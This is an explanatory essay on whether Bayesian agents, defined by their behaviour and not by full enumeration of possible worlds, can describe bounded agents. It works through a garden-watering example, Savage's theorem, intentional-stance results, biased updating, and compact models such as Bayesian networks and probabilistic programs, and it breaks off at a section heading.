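# Bayesian agents defined by behaviour, and whether they can model bounded agents

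## What is a Bayesian agent, and what changes when it is defined by its behaviour?

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The agent has to act well by its own beliefs, even if it doesn't know how the world really is. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have long used this as a model of rational choice. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) credits the formal version to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947.

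The calculation normally used to introduce a Bayesian agent very quickly comes to require more time and memory than people or computers have. Some conclude that the model cannot describe humans, or any real decision-maker. Others reply that the calculation only specifies what the agent does, and that an agent could do the same things using less time and memory.

### Eight worlds

Three facts describe a garden this morning: whether it rained in the night, whether the sprinkler ran in the night, and whether the grass is wet. Each is true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, or "worlds". The university lecture slides *Bayes Nets for Representing and Reasoning About Uncertainty* (Williams, 2007) give the probabilities. Rain falls on 40% of nights, and the sprinkler runs on 20% of nights, whatever the weather. The grass is wet 95% of the time after both, 90% after either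 one alone and 10% after neither. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of each world. For example, the world with rain, no sprinkler and wet grass has probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288.

Suppose the agent also keeps a vegetable bed that the rain reaches but the sprinkler does not, and each morning it decides whether to water the bed by hand. A moist bed is worth 10 units of utility, and carrying the water reduces utility by 4. Watering therefore yields 6 in every world, while leaving the bed yields 10 if it rained and 0 if it did not.

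| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass | Probability at the start | Probability after seeing wet grass | Utility of watering | Utility of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | wet | 0.076 | 0.146 | 6 | 10 |
| yes | on | dry | 0.004 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| yes | off | wet | 0.288 | 0.554 | 6 | 10 |
| yes | off | dry | 0.032 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| no | on | wet | 0.108 | 0.208 | 6 | 0 |
| no | on | dry | 0.012 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
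| no | off | wet | 0.048 | 0.092 | 6 | 0 |
| no | off | dry | 0.432 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Now the agent looks out and sees wet grass. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each world $w$ after an observation $e$:

$$P(w \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid w)\,P(w)}{P(e)}$$

Each world in the table specifies whether the grass is wet, so $P(e \mid w)$ is 1 in the four wet rows and 0 in the four dry rows. Updating therefore means removing the dry rows and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.52, so that they sum to 1 again. The probability of rain rises from 0.40 to 0.364 / 0.52 = 0.70, and the probability that the sprinkler ran rises from 0.20 to 0.35.

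To choose, the agent computes the expected utility of each action $a$ over the whole list:

$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid e)\,U(a, w)$$

Before the agent looks outside, not watering the bed is worth 0.40 × 10 = 4, less than the 6 for watering. After the agent sees the wet grass, not watering is worth 0.70 × 10 = 7, so it doesn't water the bed.

This procedure, called enumeration, works on any problem that someone can write out as such a table, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the table's length, so $n$ facts give $2^n$ worlds. Ten facts give 1,024 worlds, and Williams puts the practical limit for building such a table at about ten facts. Three hundred facts give roughly 2 × 10^90 worlds, far more than the number of protons and neutrons in the observable universe, which an astrophysicist estimates at about 3 × 10^78 (University of Illinois, *Lots and Lots of Atoms in the Universe*, 2007).

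Three hundred facts would hardly describe the contents of one kitchen. An agent that plans ahead also needs probabilities for whole histories, and even the three garden facts, followed for a hundred days, give $2^{300}$ histories.

### Policy and program

The gardener's behaviour is much simpler than the calculation behind it. The agent can only see that the grass is wet or dry. If the grass is dry, the probability of rain is 0.036 / 0.48 = 0.075 and leaving the bed unwatered is worth 0.75, so the agent waters. If the grass is wet, it does nothing. A moisture sensor wired to a pump would do the same without using any probabilities.

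Give the agent a second observation, the sprinkler's timer, and the rule stays short. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler ran, the sprinkler accounts for the wetness, the probability of rain is only 0.41, and the agent should water. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, rain stands at 0.86 and the agent should leave the bed. With dry grass it should water either way. One extra wire takes care of this. (Somebody had to work the rule out beforehand, of course, and it is right only for these numbers. If rain fell on one night in five, wet grass alone would put rain at 0.47, and an agent that saw only the grass should water every day.)

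Russell and Subramanian made the underlying distinction precise. On one side they put the agent function, a mapping from everything the agent has observed so far to an action:

$$f : \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

Here $\mathbf{O}^t$ is the set of possible observation sequences up to any given time and $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of actions. This mapping is more commonly called the agent's policy. It describes what the agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks". The agent program, by contrast, runs on a particular machine. At each step it takes in one observation, updates some internal state and outputs an action. Many programs can produce the same policy, as the table and the sensor do. In this framework, the utility function is the designer's measure of how well things went, and the program need not contain a copy of it.

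Every program produces some policy, but many policies have no program that produces them on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian write $\mathit{Feasible}(M)$ for the set of policies that machine $M$ can produce. This set is much smaller than the set of policies that are computable in principle, because actions have to arrive on time. While a program is still computing, it outputs a null action, which counts as part of its behaviour.

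Their example is chess under tournament rules on a personal computer. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move in each position, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on the clock. No program on that computer always plays the best move in time. Their remedy was to change the standard to bounded optimality, which a program meets if it is the best one the machine can run.

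On any real computer, an agent that works by enumeration would never act in a world of 300 facts, because it would never finish computing. The textbook Bayesian agent would therefore not count as Bayesian if judged by its actual behaviour. A behavioural definition has to refer instead to the actions that enumeration would pick if computing took no time, and any agent that meets this definition in a large world must use some method other than enumeration.

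### The argument of 2024

In their April 2024 post *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agents, suggest that most people picture a system that follows three steps. It lists every possible state or trajectory of the world and assigns a probability to each. When an observation comes in, it updates every entry by Bayes' rule. To act, it computes the utility of each action under every entry, averages those utilities weighted by the entries' probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average.

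Wentworth and Lorell then point out that, by the usual definition, an agent is Bayesian if its behaviour matches this picture. It can run any program that produces the same policy as the three steps. People still focus on the internals, and so come to believe that a Bayesian model is incompatible with features of real agents, especially humans, that Wentworth and Lorell think it can handle quite well.

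Part of this seems right as a matter of logic. The fact that nobody lists every possible world in their head is no objection to a definition that concerns only behaviour. To argue that the model fails because brains are too small, a critic has to show that no program small and fast enough for a brain has the required policy.

But Wentworth and Lorell also need to show that such a program exists, since the definition doesn't guarantee it. They sketch an agent with a compact model of the world with reusable parts, updates that usually stay local, and choices that compare options only where the options differ. They call the updating algorithm for large models an open problem and say they do not have the whole story. To capture some of the ways people are inconsistent, they also suppose that the agent stores the results of earlier calculations, and that these stored values can come to conflict.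 They acknowledge that such an agent no longer behaves in a strictly Bayesian way.

### Tractable and NP-hard

A different program can often compute the same function in fewer steps. Multiplying 345 by 678 on paper takes nine single-digit products and some adding up, while repeated addition would take hundreds of steps. For other problems, nobody has found a comparable shortcut. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For an input of size 100, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. P is the class of problems with such a method. NP is the class of problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding it was hard. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a jigsaw, which may take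 a painstaking search to assemble but can be checked by looking at the finished puzzle. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. So no NP-hard problem is tractable unless P equals NP. Most researchers doubt that it does, but nobody has proved or disproved it. Mole lists probabilistic inference, the updating step of a Bayesian agent, among the NP-hard problems.

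Calling a problem NP-hard does not mean that it needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) recounts. Under that hypothesis, 3-SAT, an NP-hard logic problem, would need exponential time. OpenAI's method is faster than exponential but not polynomial, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, so P versus NP is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* treats running times such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, which lie between polynomial and exponential, as something like borderline cases of feasibility.

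A problem can be NP-hard even if many of its cases are easy, because the label applies to methods that must solve every case, including the worst. Mole gives the example of Tetris, where perfect play is NP-hard. The proof uses sequences of blocks designed to be difficult, so we can infer little from it about the random blocks that real players get. We rarely know how often a brain faces the hard cases.

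### Three claims

A bounded agent has limited time, memory or information. People who call such an agent Bayesian could mean quite different things.

An agent is an **exact match** if it takes the same action as the ideal enumerating agent, on time, after every possible sequence of observations. The moisture sensor is an exact match in a world of eight rows. In a world of hundreds of facts, whether a machine $M$ can run an exact match depends on whether the ideal policy belongs to $\mathit{Feasible}(M)$. The NP-hardness of inference is a reason to doubt that it does, but not a proof for any particular world, because that world may have enough structure to make its cases easy.

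A claim of approximate match means nothing until someone specifies how to measure closeness and how close is close enough. Suppose the correct probability of rain, given wet grass, is 0.70. A gardener who puts it at 0.65 still leaves the bed unwatered and loses nothing, but one who puts it at 0.58 waters the bed and loses one unit of expected utility. Whether a small error in belief reduces expected utility depends on the decision that relies on it.

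**Description.** An observer finds some probabilities and utilities under which the agent's actions were the best available, and describes the agent as if it held them. This is the least demanding of the claims. With the same beliefs about the weather, watering the bed when the grass is dry and leaving it when the grass is wet is optimal for any disutility of carrying water between 3 and 9.25 units, so the behaviour does not determine the utilities. An observer with enough freedom to choose both the probabilities and the utilities can describe many things this way, including a sensor that somebody wired up by guesswork.

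An agent whose behaviour exactly matches a Bayesian model can be described as Bayesian, but that description guarantees very little about how the agent would act in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Wentworth and Lorell define a Bayesian agent by an exact match, but their explanation of human inconsistency needs only an approximate one. So even if that explanation succeeded, it would not show that people meet the definition.

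## Which behaviour shows that an agent is Bayesian?

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed when an observer can infer an agent's beliefs and values from its choices alone. He listed conditions on an agent's preferences and proved that any agent that meets them chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under one probability distribution. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already derived utilities from choices among gambles, but they took the probabilities as given. Savage derived the probabilities as well, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) credits this step with justifying subjective priors in Bayesian statistics.

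### Savage's theorem

Savage's agent chooses between acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to every state of the world. A simplified garden has two states, rain and no rain, and three consequences: a moist bed without work, a moist bed with work, and a dry bed without work. Leaving the bed alone is the act that yields a moist bed without work if it rained and a dry bed without work if it did not. Two states and three consequences give 3² = 9 acts. A gardener could not carry out most of them (one makes the bed dry if it rained and moist if it did not), but the agent still needs a preference between every pair. With all eight worlds as states, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 acts and about 21.5 million pairs.

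In plain words, the main postulates are these:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive: if it prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, it prefers $f$ to $h$.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- An agent that prefers one consequence to another prefers it in every event that it considers possible.
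- An agent that would rather bet on rain than on the sprinkler for one prize would do so for any other prize.
- Whenever the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into events so improbable that changing the consequence in any one of them would not reverse the preference.

Two further postulates exclude an agent that is indifferent to everything and extend the theorem to infinitely many consequences.

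The sure-thing principle is probably the most important condition. Suppose the gardener prefers the first of two acts that both leave the bed moist when the grass is wet, and differ only in what happens when the grass is dry. Both acts are then changed so that the bed is dry when the grass is wet. If the gardener now prefers the second act, no probabilities and utilities fit both choices, because in each choice the states with wet grass add the same amount to the expected utility of both acts.

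We can infer an agent's probabilities from its bets. The betting postulate lets us rank events from less to more probable, and the postulate about improbable events lets us turn this ranking into numbers. For example, suppose a gardener considers each of the 100 balls in an urn equally likely to be drawn. If the gardener is indifferent between winning a prize if it rained and winning the same prize if one of 40 chosen balls is drawn, the gardener's probability that it rained is 0.40. We can then infer utilities from choices between gambles. If a moist bed without work has a utility of 10 and a dry bed has a utility of 0, a gardener who is indifferent between a moist bed with work and a 60% chance of a moist bed without work (otherwise a dry one) gives the moist bed with work a utility of 6.

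Savage proved that for such an agent there are a probability $P$ and a utility $u$ such that

$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \ge \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

where $f \succsim g$ means that the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) Only one $P$ works. The utility is fixed except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature that one can give in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The postulate about improbable events needs infinitely many states, so the garden is too small for the theorem until someone adds the urn or a long series of coin tosses. *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states* (1992) gives conditions that do without them.

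All of this concerns preferences at a single time. To derive Bayes' rule, theorists also assume dynamic consistency, which means that once an agent receives new information, it makes the choices it had planned to make. A gardener who plans not to water the flower bed if the grass is wet, but sees wet grass and waters the bed anyway, is dynamically inconsistent. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) credits Ghirardato (2002) with the result that Bayes' rule is the only dynamically consistent way to update.

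### Two gardeners who make the same choices

Savage's unique probability depends on an easily overlooked assumption. Two gardeners, A and B, agree about how often the grass is wet when it has rained and when it hasn't.

| | Gardener A | Gardener B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Utility of a moist bed without work, if it rained / if not | 10 / 10 | 20 / 7.5 |
| Utility of a moist bed with work, if it rained / if not | 6 / 6 | 12 / 4.5 |
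| Utility of a dry bed, if it rained / if not | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Expected utility of watering, before looking | 6 | 6 |
| Expected utility of leaving, before looking | 4 | 4 |
| Expected utility of watering, after wet grass | 6 | 8 |
| Expected utility of leaving, after wet grass | 7 | 9.33 |

B thinks rain half as likely as A does but cares twice as much about what happens when it rains. B's utilities in the dry state are lower by the matching factor, 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. In general, two agents rank all acts in the same way if, for every state $s$ and consequence $c$,

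$$P_B(s)\,u_B(c,s) = P_A(s)\,u_A(c,s)$$

Seeing the grass rescales all of B's expected utilities by the same factor, so the two gardeners continue to make the same choices. No evidence will make their choices differ as long as they agree on how probable that evidence is in each state. The difference between them is still real, because if both adopted a weather service's 50% probability of rain, A would water (expected utility 6 against 5) and B would leave the bed unwatered (10 against 8.25).

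Assuming state-independent utility removes the ambiguity. If a moist bed must be worth the same whatever the weather, B's utilities are ruled out and only A's probability remains. Savage's postulates do not imply this assumption. They require the gardener to rank the consequences in the same order in both states, and B meets that requirement. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that the assumption has no behavioural content, that infinitely many priors fit the same preferences, and that nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are the agent's actual beliefs. The same problem arises in ordinary choices. Someone who pays a high price for flood insurance may think a flood likely, or may expect to need money more if the house floods.

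*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two systems of axioms for preferences that depend on the state of the world. One guarantees a unique subjective probability, but the other does not because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability.

Both gardeners count as Bayesian under a behavioural definition. The ambiguity doesn't affect whether an agent qualifies, but it matters when we want to infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour.

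### Any policy maximises something

Savage assumes that we know the agent's preference between every pair of acts. An observer of a real agent usually has only its policy, which is much easier to fit with beliefs and a utility function. We can assign utility 1 to every complete history of observations and actions in which each action is the one the policy picks, and 0 to every other history. The policy then has an expected utility of 1 under any beliefs, and no other policy does better. This works for the moisture sensor, for a sensor wired backwards, and for a stone, whose only action is to do nothing. If a fit of this kind were enough to make something Bayesian, anything with a policy would be Bayesian.

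One reply is to restrict the utilities. Suppose the observer insists that only the bed and the work matter, at the values given for A, and leaves the gardener's prior free. A gardener who sees only the grass has four possible policies:

| Policy | Expected utility if it rained | Expected utility if it did not | Best if the prior probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always water | 6 | 6 | below 0.30 |
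| Water only if the grass is dry | 9.64 | 4.44 | 0.30 to 0.925 |
| Never water | 10 | 0 | above 0.925 |
| Water only if the grass is wet | 6.36 | 1.56 | (never best) |

The backwards sensor now fails, because watering only when the grass is dry does better in both kinds of weather. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem of 1947 covers the other three cases. Under certain assumptions, a decision rule that no other rule beats in this way is the best one for some prior. So with the utilities fixed, an observer can use behaviour to refute the Bayesian description and to narrow down the agent's beliefs. But the observer had to assume those utilities, and a gardener who hated moist beds and enjoyed carrying water might well water only when the grass is wet.

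Another reply is to allow any utility and charge for its complexity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a system. Someone who takes the physical stance works from its mechanism, and someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two into a calculation. They describe a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises. Each kind of description starts with a probability of one half, which the descriptions of that kind share out among themselves. In the ideal version, each extra bit in a description halves its share. Bayes' rule then gives

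$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability of the observed behaviour under all the goals, weighted by their shares, and $M_d$ is the same average for the devices.

Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" is short but doesn't explain the parabola, so Newtonian physics is the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo reacts to the board without searching ahead, but it is far easier to describe by its goal of winning at Go than by its long list of weights. The comparison uses only behaviour, so the network's lack of search doesn't rule out calling it an agent.

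Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 10^14 fixed rules. Under the agent description, it pursues one of the four balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was still almost 100,000 times as probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because hardly any simple reactive rule would have reached it.

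The result depends on which kinds of agent the observer allows for. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The observer classed it as an agent if agents could change goals, and as a device otherwise. If the method penalises devices for running time but not agents for planning time, almost anything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest a larger penalty on goals to compensate. But this still leaves out planning time, which matters for bounded agents. The grid experiments also assumed that the triangle knew the map, so they tested only whether it pursued a goal, not whether it updated its beliefs.

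### Biased updating that passes as Bayesian

Experimenters often avoid inferring beliefs from actions by asking people for their probabilities before and after they see some evidence. The experimenters still don't know how people interpreted the evidence. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that such an experiment tests the theory of updating together with the subjects' own ideas about how the experiment works. They show that if those ideas are unrestricted, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including patterns that look like overconfidence or a refusal to change one's mind. The theory becomes testable again when the experiment limits what subjects can reasonably suppose, for instance by generating the information in front of them.

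Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, found out exactly when a biased rule for updating is equivalent to correct updating with a wrong model. A model here is a set of probabilities for each observation in each state. Their condition is that the prior lies strictly inside the range of the posteriors that the rule produces. (With more than two states, "inside the range" means inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the posteriors.)

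A gardener might update only half as far as the evidence warrants. If the prior probability of rain is 0.40 and the correct posteriors are 0.70 after wet grass and 0.075 after dry grass, this gardener stops at 0.55 and 0.2375. Since 0.40 lies between these two numbers, there is a model under which Bayes' rule produces them. In that model, wet grass is a weaker sign of rain than it really is, occurring after 71.5% of rainy nights (the true figure is 91%) and 39% of dry nights (the true figure is 26%). A gardener who believed this model and applied Bayes' rule perfectly would report the same probabilities. The model also correctly implies that the grass is wet on 52% of mornings.

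If a gardener's probability of rain rises from 0.40 to 0.70 after wet grass and to 0.45 after dry grass, no model of wet and dry grass fits, because a Bayesian expects the posterior to equal the prior on average, and both posteriors are above the prior. An agent who neglects base rates can fail in the same way. In a desert where it rains on one night in twenty, a gardener who ignored that fact and started from even odds would reach 0.78 after wet grass and 0.11 after dry grass, both above 0.05. Bohren and Hauser note, though, that such a rule passes if the observer lets the agent have a wrong prior. The desert gardener's updates are then exactly Bayesian, starting from the belief that it rains every other night.

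The observer can also assume that the agent considered observations possible that never occur. Bohren and Hauser exclude models with such observations, but they describe work by Molavi that allows them and needs only very mild conditions for behaviour to count as Bayesian. For example, the gardener whose probability always rises might have believed in a third kind of morning, with frost on the grass, which would have lowered the probability to 0.10. If frost never comes to this garden, the observer cannot check this.

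Even where a model exists, several usually do. Suppose the grass can be soaked, damp or dry, and the gardener's posteriors are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10. A gardener who expects damp grass on 80% of mornings and one who expects it on 20% can both have exactly these posteriors. Bohren and Hauser's main theorem says what settles the matter, namely the agent's forecast $\rho(z)$ of how often it will see each observation and so hold each posterior. The forecast has to average to the prior and must cover the posteriors that the rule really produces and no others. Then there is essentially one model, which for a finite list of observations is

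$$\hat{P}(z \mid s) = \frac{h_s(z)\,\rho(z)}{P(s)}$$

where $h_s(z)$ is the probability the agent gives to state $s$ after observing $z$. Experimenters can ask for such forecasts. Forecasts also affect behaviour directly when an agent has to decide in advance whether some information is worth paying for.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, object that asking only whether some model exists gives the observer too much freedom. They study an agent whose choices the observer sees before and after each signal, as the announced probabilities of the signals vary. The choices meet five conditions exactly when the agent updates correctly on the announced probabilities. One of these conditions, homogeneity, is that only the ratios of the probabilities matter. An agent that meets only the other four is still Bayesian, but it puts weight $\tau$ on the announced source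 and $1-\tau$ on some other source of its own.

Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money. A relative asks with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 when not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is two to one in both cases, so an agent who fully trusts the message and starts with even odds would put the probability of need at 67% for both. But a scammer always asks. If the agent gives a 1% probability to a scam, the probability of need falls to 66% for the relative and 50% for the acquaintance. This difference reflects reasonable suspicion, though it can look like a violation of Bayes' rule. In an experiment by Hu (2026) that Noor and Yang report, 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not fully confident in the source. This account rules out more than a test that only requires some model to exist, because an agent that breaks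 any of the other four conditions fails.

### Optimal policies and limited memory

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an observer who knows an agent's entire policy and nothing else about it. They represent the policy as a transducer, which gives a probability for each possible next action. After each action and observation, it becomes a new transducer that represents the rest of the policy given that history. The observer then looks for a teleo-environment, which is an imagined world that responds to actions with observations and also emits a success signal that the agent never sees. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. The teleo-environment represents the beliefs and the goal that the observer attributes to the agent, and it need not resemble the agent's actual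 environment.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same three researchers prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. For any such policy, they construct a teleo-environment in which each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the agent does exactly what the policy says. After any deviation, success is impossible. An agent that follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1, whereas any other policy has some chance of deviating before its first success. The theorem is a formal version of the triviality objection, and McGregor and colleagues present it as a challenge to attempts such as *Agents and Devices* to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour.

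I doubt that it is fatal to them.

The constructed teleo-environment contains a full copy of the policy, so describing it takes at least about as many bits as describing the device, and it loses its appeal if we penalise complexity. However, the answer then depends on how the observer measures complexity. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework has no way to rank one attribution above another, and they suspect that bounded rationality may provide one.

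Their other main result concerns Bayesian filtering, which is repeated updating of beliefs about something that changes, such as the position of a moving object. If a policy is optimal among all policies for some teleo-environment, then after any history the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, conditioning on the actions and observations so far, but it also conditions on the absence of any success so far, even though the agent cannot see whether it has succeeded.

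The peculiarity comes from the goal of succeeding at least once. For example, an agent's first step might succeed with probability 0.9 and lead to situation X, and otherwise lead to situation Y. The agent cannot tell X from Y. Succeeding again would require action A in X and action B in Y. X is much more likely, but in X the agent has already succeeded and nothing it does matters any more, so it should choose B. The observer can also get ordinary Bayesian updating, without the extra condition, by rewriting the teleo-environment so that success never occurs more than once, which leaves every policy's chance of success unchanged. The observer can therefore interpret every policy that is optimal without constraints as ordinary Bayesian filtering for some environment.

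The proof works by splicing one policy into another. If the rest of an optimal policy were not optimal after some history, one could replace it with something better after that history alone. The spliced policy would do better overall, so the original could not have been optimal. For an agent with limits, this argument works only if the spliced policy is also within those limits. McGregor and colleagues call a set of permitted policies a constrained class. The class of all deterministic policies meets this condition, since splicing two of them gives another. Classes of policies that run on a fixed number of memory states generally do not, because an agent needs memory to recognise the history after which it should switch.

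The absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997, shows that the best policy for a whole problem may not be the best for the part that remains. In McGregor and colleagues' version, a driver on a motorway with identical exits wants to take the second one but has no memory, and so must use the same probabilities at every exit. If the driver continues with probability $p$ and exits with probability $1-p$, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it is 1/4. Once the driver has passed the first exit, someone who updated on this would take the next exit for certain. The driver still exits with probability 1/2, and so succeeds half the time. Another memoryless driver who had passed the first exit but had a higher probability of exiting would succeed more often.

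The same problem can arise without randomness. In another example, a machine with $n$ memory states has to make a special opening move and afterwards repeat whichever of $n$ symbols it saw last. Perfect repetition takes all $n$ states, which leaves none for the opening move. The best machine gives up some accuracy so that it can make the opening move, and its policy after that move is worse than an almost perfect repeater's.

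No Bayesian who began with the right beliefs about the driver's problem and kept updating them would behave as the driver does. An observer can still interpret the driver as Bayesian, for example by imagining a world in which success does not depend on what the driver does, but that interpretation no longer describes the problem the driver is solving.

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality means doing best among the policies that a machine can produce, the set $\mathit{Feasible}(M)$. An agent can therefore run the best program its machine allows and still fail Wentworth and Lorell's definition. The driver does this, because an enumerating agent with a memory would take the second exit every time.

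## How can an agent hold and update beliefs without listing every possible world?

Wentworth and Lorell avoid enumeration by using a network of local dependencies instead of a table of worlds, writing that network as a short program, and passing messages between neighbouring variables instead of going through every world. The first two steps save memory and the third saves time. These steps help the behavioural definition only if the agent still arrives at the probabilities that enumeration would have given it.

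### Networks instead of tables

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable has arrows pointing to it from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. The agent stores only the probability of each variable given its parents, and multiplies these to get the probability of a whole world. In the garden, arrows run from the rain and the sprinkler to the grass. The agent needs six numbers, one for the rain, one for the sprinkler and four for the grass. The full table takes seven, because its eight probabilities sum to 1 and the last follows from the others.

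Saving one number is hardly worth the trouble, but the gap grows quickly. Suppose 30 yes-or-no variables record whether it rained on each day of a month, and each day's weather depends directly only on the day before. Then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_{30}) = P(x_1)\prod_{i=2}^{30} P(x_i \mid x_{i-1})$$

The first day takes one number and each of the other 29 takes two, so the agent stores 59 numbers. The full table needs 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823. In general, if each of $n$ yes-or-no variables has at most $k$ parents, the agent needs at most $n \times 2^k$ numbers, so for a fixed $k$ the storage grows only in proportion to $n$.

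The 59 numbers reproduce the full table exactly, provided that the independence shown in the diagram holds in the world. Once the agent knows whether it rained on the 12th, learning the weather on the 11th must not change its probability of rain on the 13th. If wet spells tended to end after exactly four days, the agent would need arrows from each of the previous four days, and up to 16 numbers per day.

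Variables with many parents are a problem for the same reason. The QMR-DT network for medical diagnosis, which Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, used in their experiments, links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings. A finding with 20 possible causes would need over a million numbers. The network avoids this by assuming that each disease has its own independent chance of failing to produce the finding:

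$$P(\text{no finding} \mid \text{diseases}) = e^{-\theta_0 - \sum_i \theta_i d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the patient has disease $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\theta_i$ is the strength of that link, and $\theta_0$ covers all other causes. The model now needs 21 numbers for twenty diseases.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that a network that grows in proportion to the world is still too big for an agent living in that world. A realistic agent would also be unsure which arrows are right, and it can't list every possible diagram. There are 25 ways to draw arrows without cycles among three variables, and about 4 × 10^18 among ten.

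### Models written as programs

Large worlds contain many copies of similar things, and a program can describe the common structure once and reuse it. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* illustrates this with the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by every smaller one down to 1. In simplified form, the model is:

```
factorial(n):
    smaller = factorial(n - 1)
    result  = 1 if n is 0, otherwise n * smaller
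```

Each line defines a variable in terms of the variables it depends on, which a diagram would show as arrows. But the first line refers to another copy of the whole model, with $n$ reduced by one, and that copy refers to a third. The full diagram never ends, because even the copy for $n = 0$ contains a copy for $n = -1$. A computer can find the factorial of 4 without the full diagram. It opens the copies for 3, 2, 1 and 0, stops there because the result for 0 doesn't depend on any further copy, and returns 24.

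Nothing in this example is random, so there are no beliefs to update. *Lazy Factored Inference for Functional Probabilistic Programming* (Pfeffer, Ruttenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses a model that builds a random list one symbol at a time. At each step there is a 50% chance that the list ends, a 30% chance that the next symbol is an "a" and a 20% chance that it is a "b". The goal is to find the probability that the finished list contains a "b". There are infinitely many possible lists, so listing them all would never finish. The method works through only the first few steps and keeps track of the probability it has not yet assigned. After three symbols, the list already contains a "b" with probability 0.278, and with probability 0.0135 the outcome is still undetermined. The answer must lie between 0.278 and 0.2915. Two more symbols narrow this to between 0.2850 and 0.2862.

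The same method did well on a harder problem, in which a hidden state moves up and down among 15 positions and produces noisy yes-or-no signals. The task was to estimate, from the first ten signals, the probability that the state would reach the top before the bottom. The method produced bounds 0.0072 apart in less than a second, while a standard method based on random sampling was still off by 0.047 after about an hour.

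For some programs, we can remove even the small remaining gap. After an "a", the list-builder is back where it started, so the probability $x$ of ever producing a "b" satisfies $x = 0.2 + 0.3x$, which gives $x = 2/7$, or about 0.286. *Exact Recursive Probabilistic Programming* (Chiang, McDonald and Shan, 2022) presents a language that derives and solves such equations automatically. One example uses an unfair coin to simulate a fair one: flip it twice, take the first flip if the two differ, and otherwise start again. This could take any number of rounds, but two linear equations give the exact answer of one half. Another example is a program that seems to add up exponentially many ways of parsing a sentence, but becomes a set of equations whose size grows with the cube of the sentence's length. A related paper, *Translating Recursive Probabilistic Programs to Factor Graph Grammars* (2020),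 turns recursive programs into grammars that generate families of diagrams, and inference does not require listing them all.

So compact models of infinite worlds exist, and exact updating is feasible for some of them. But updating is fast in these examples because of their structure, and a short program can also describe a model for which nobody knows a fast inference method.

### Updating by passing messages

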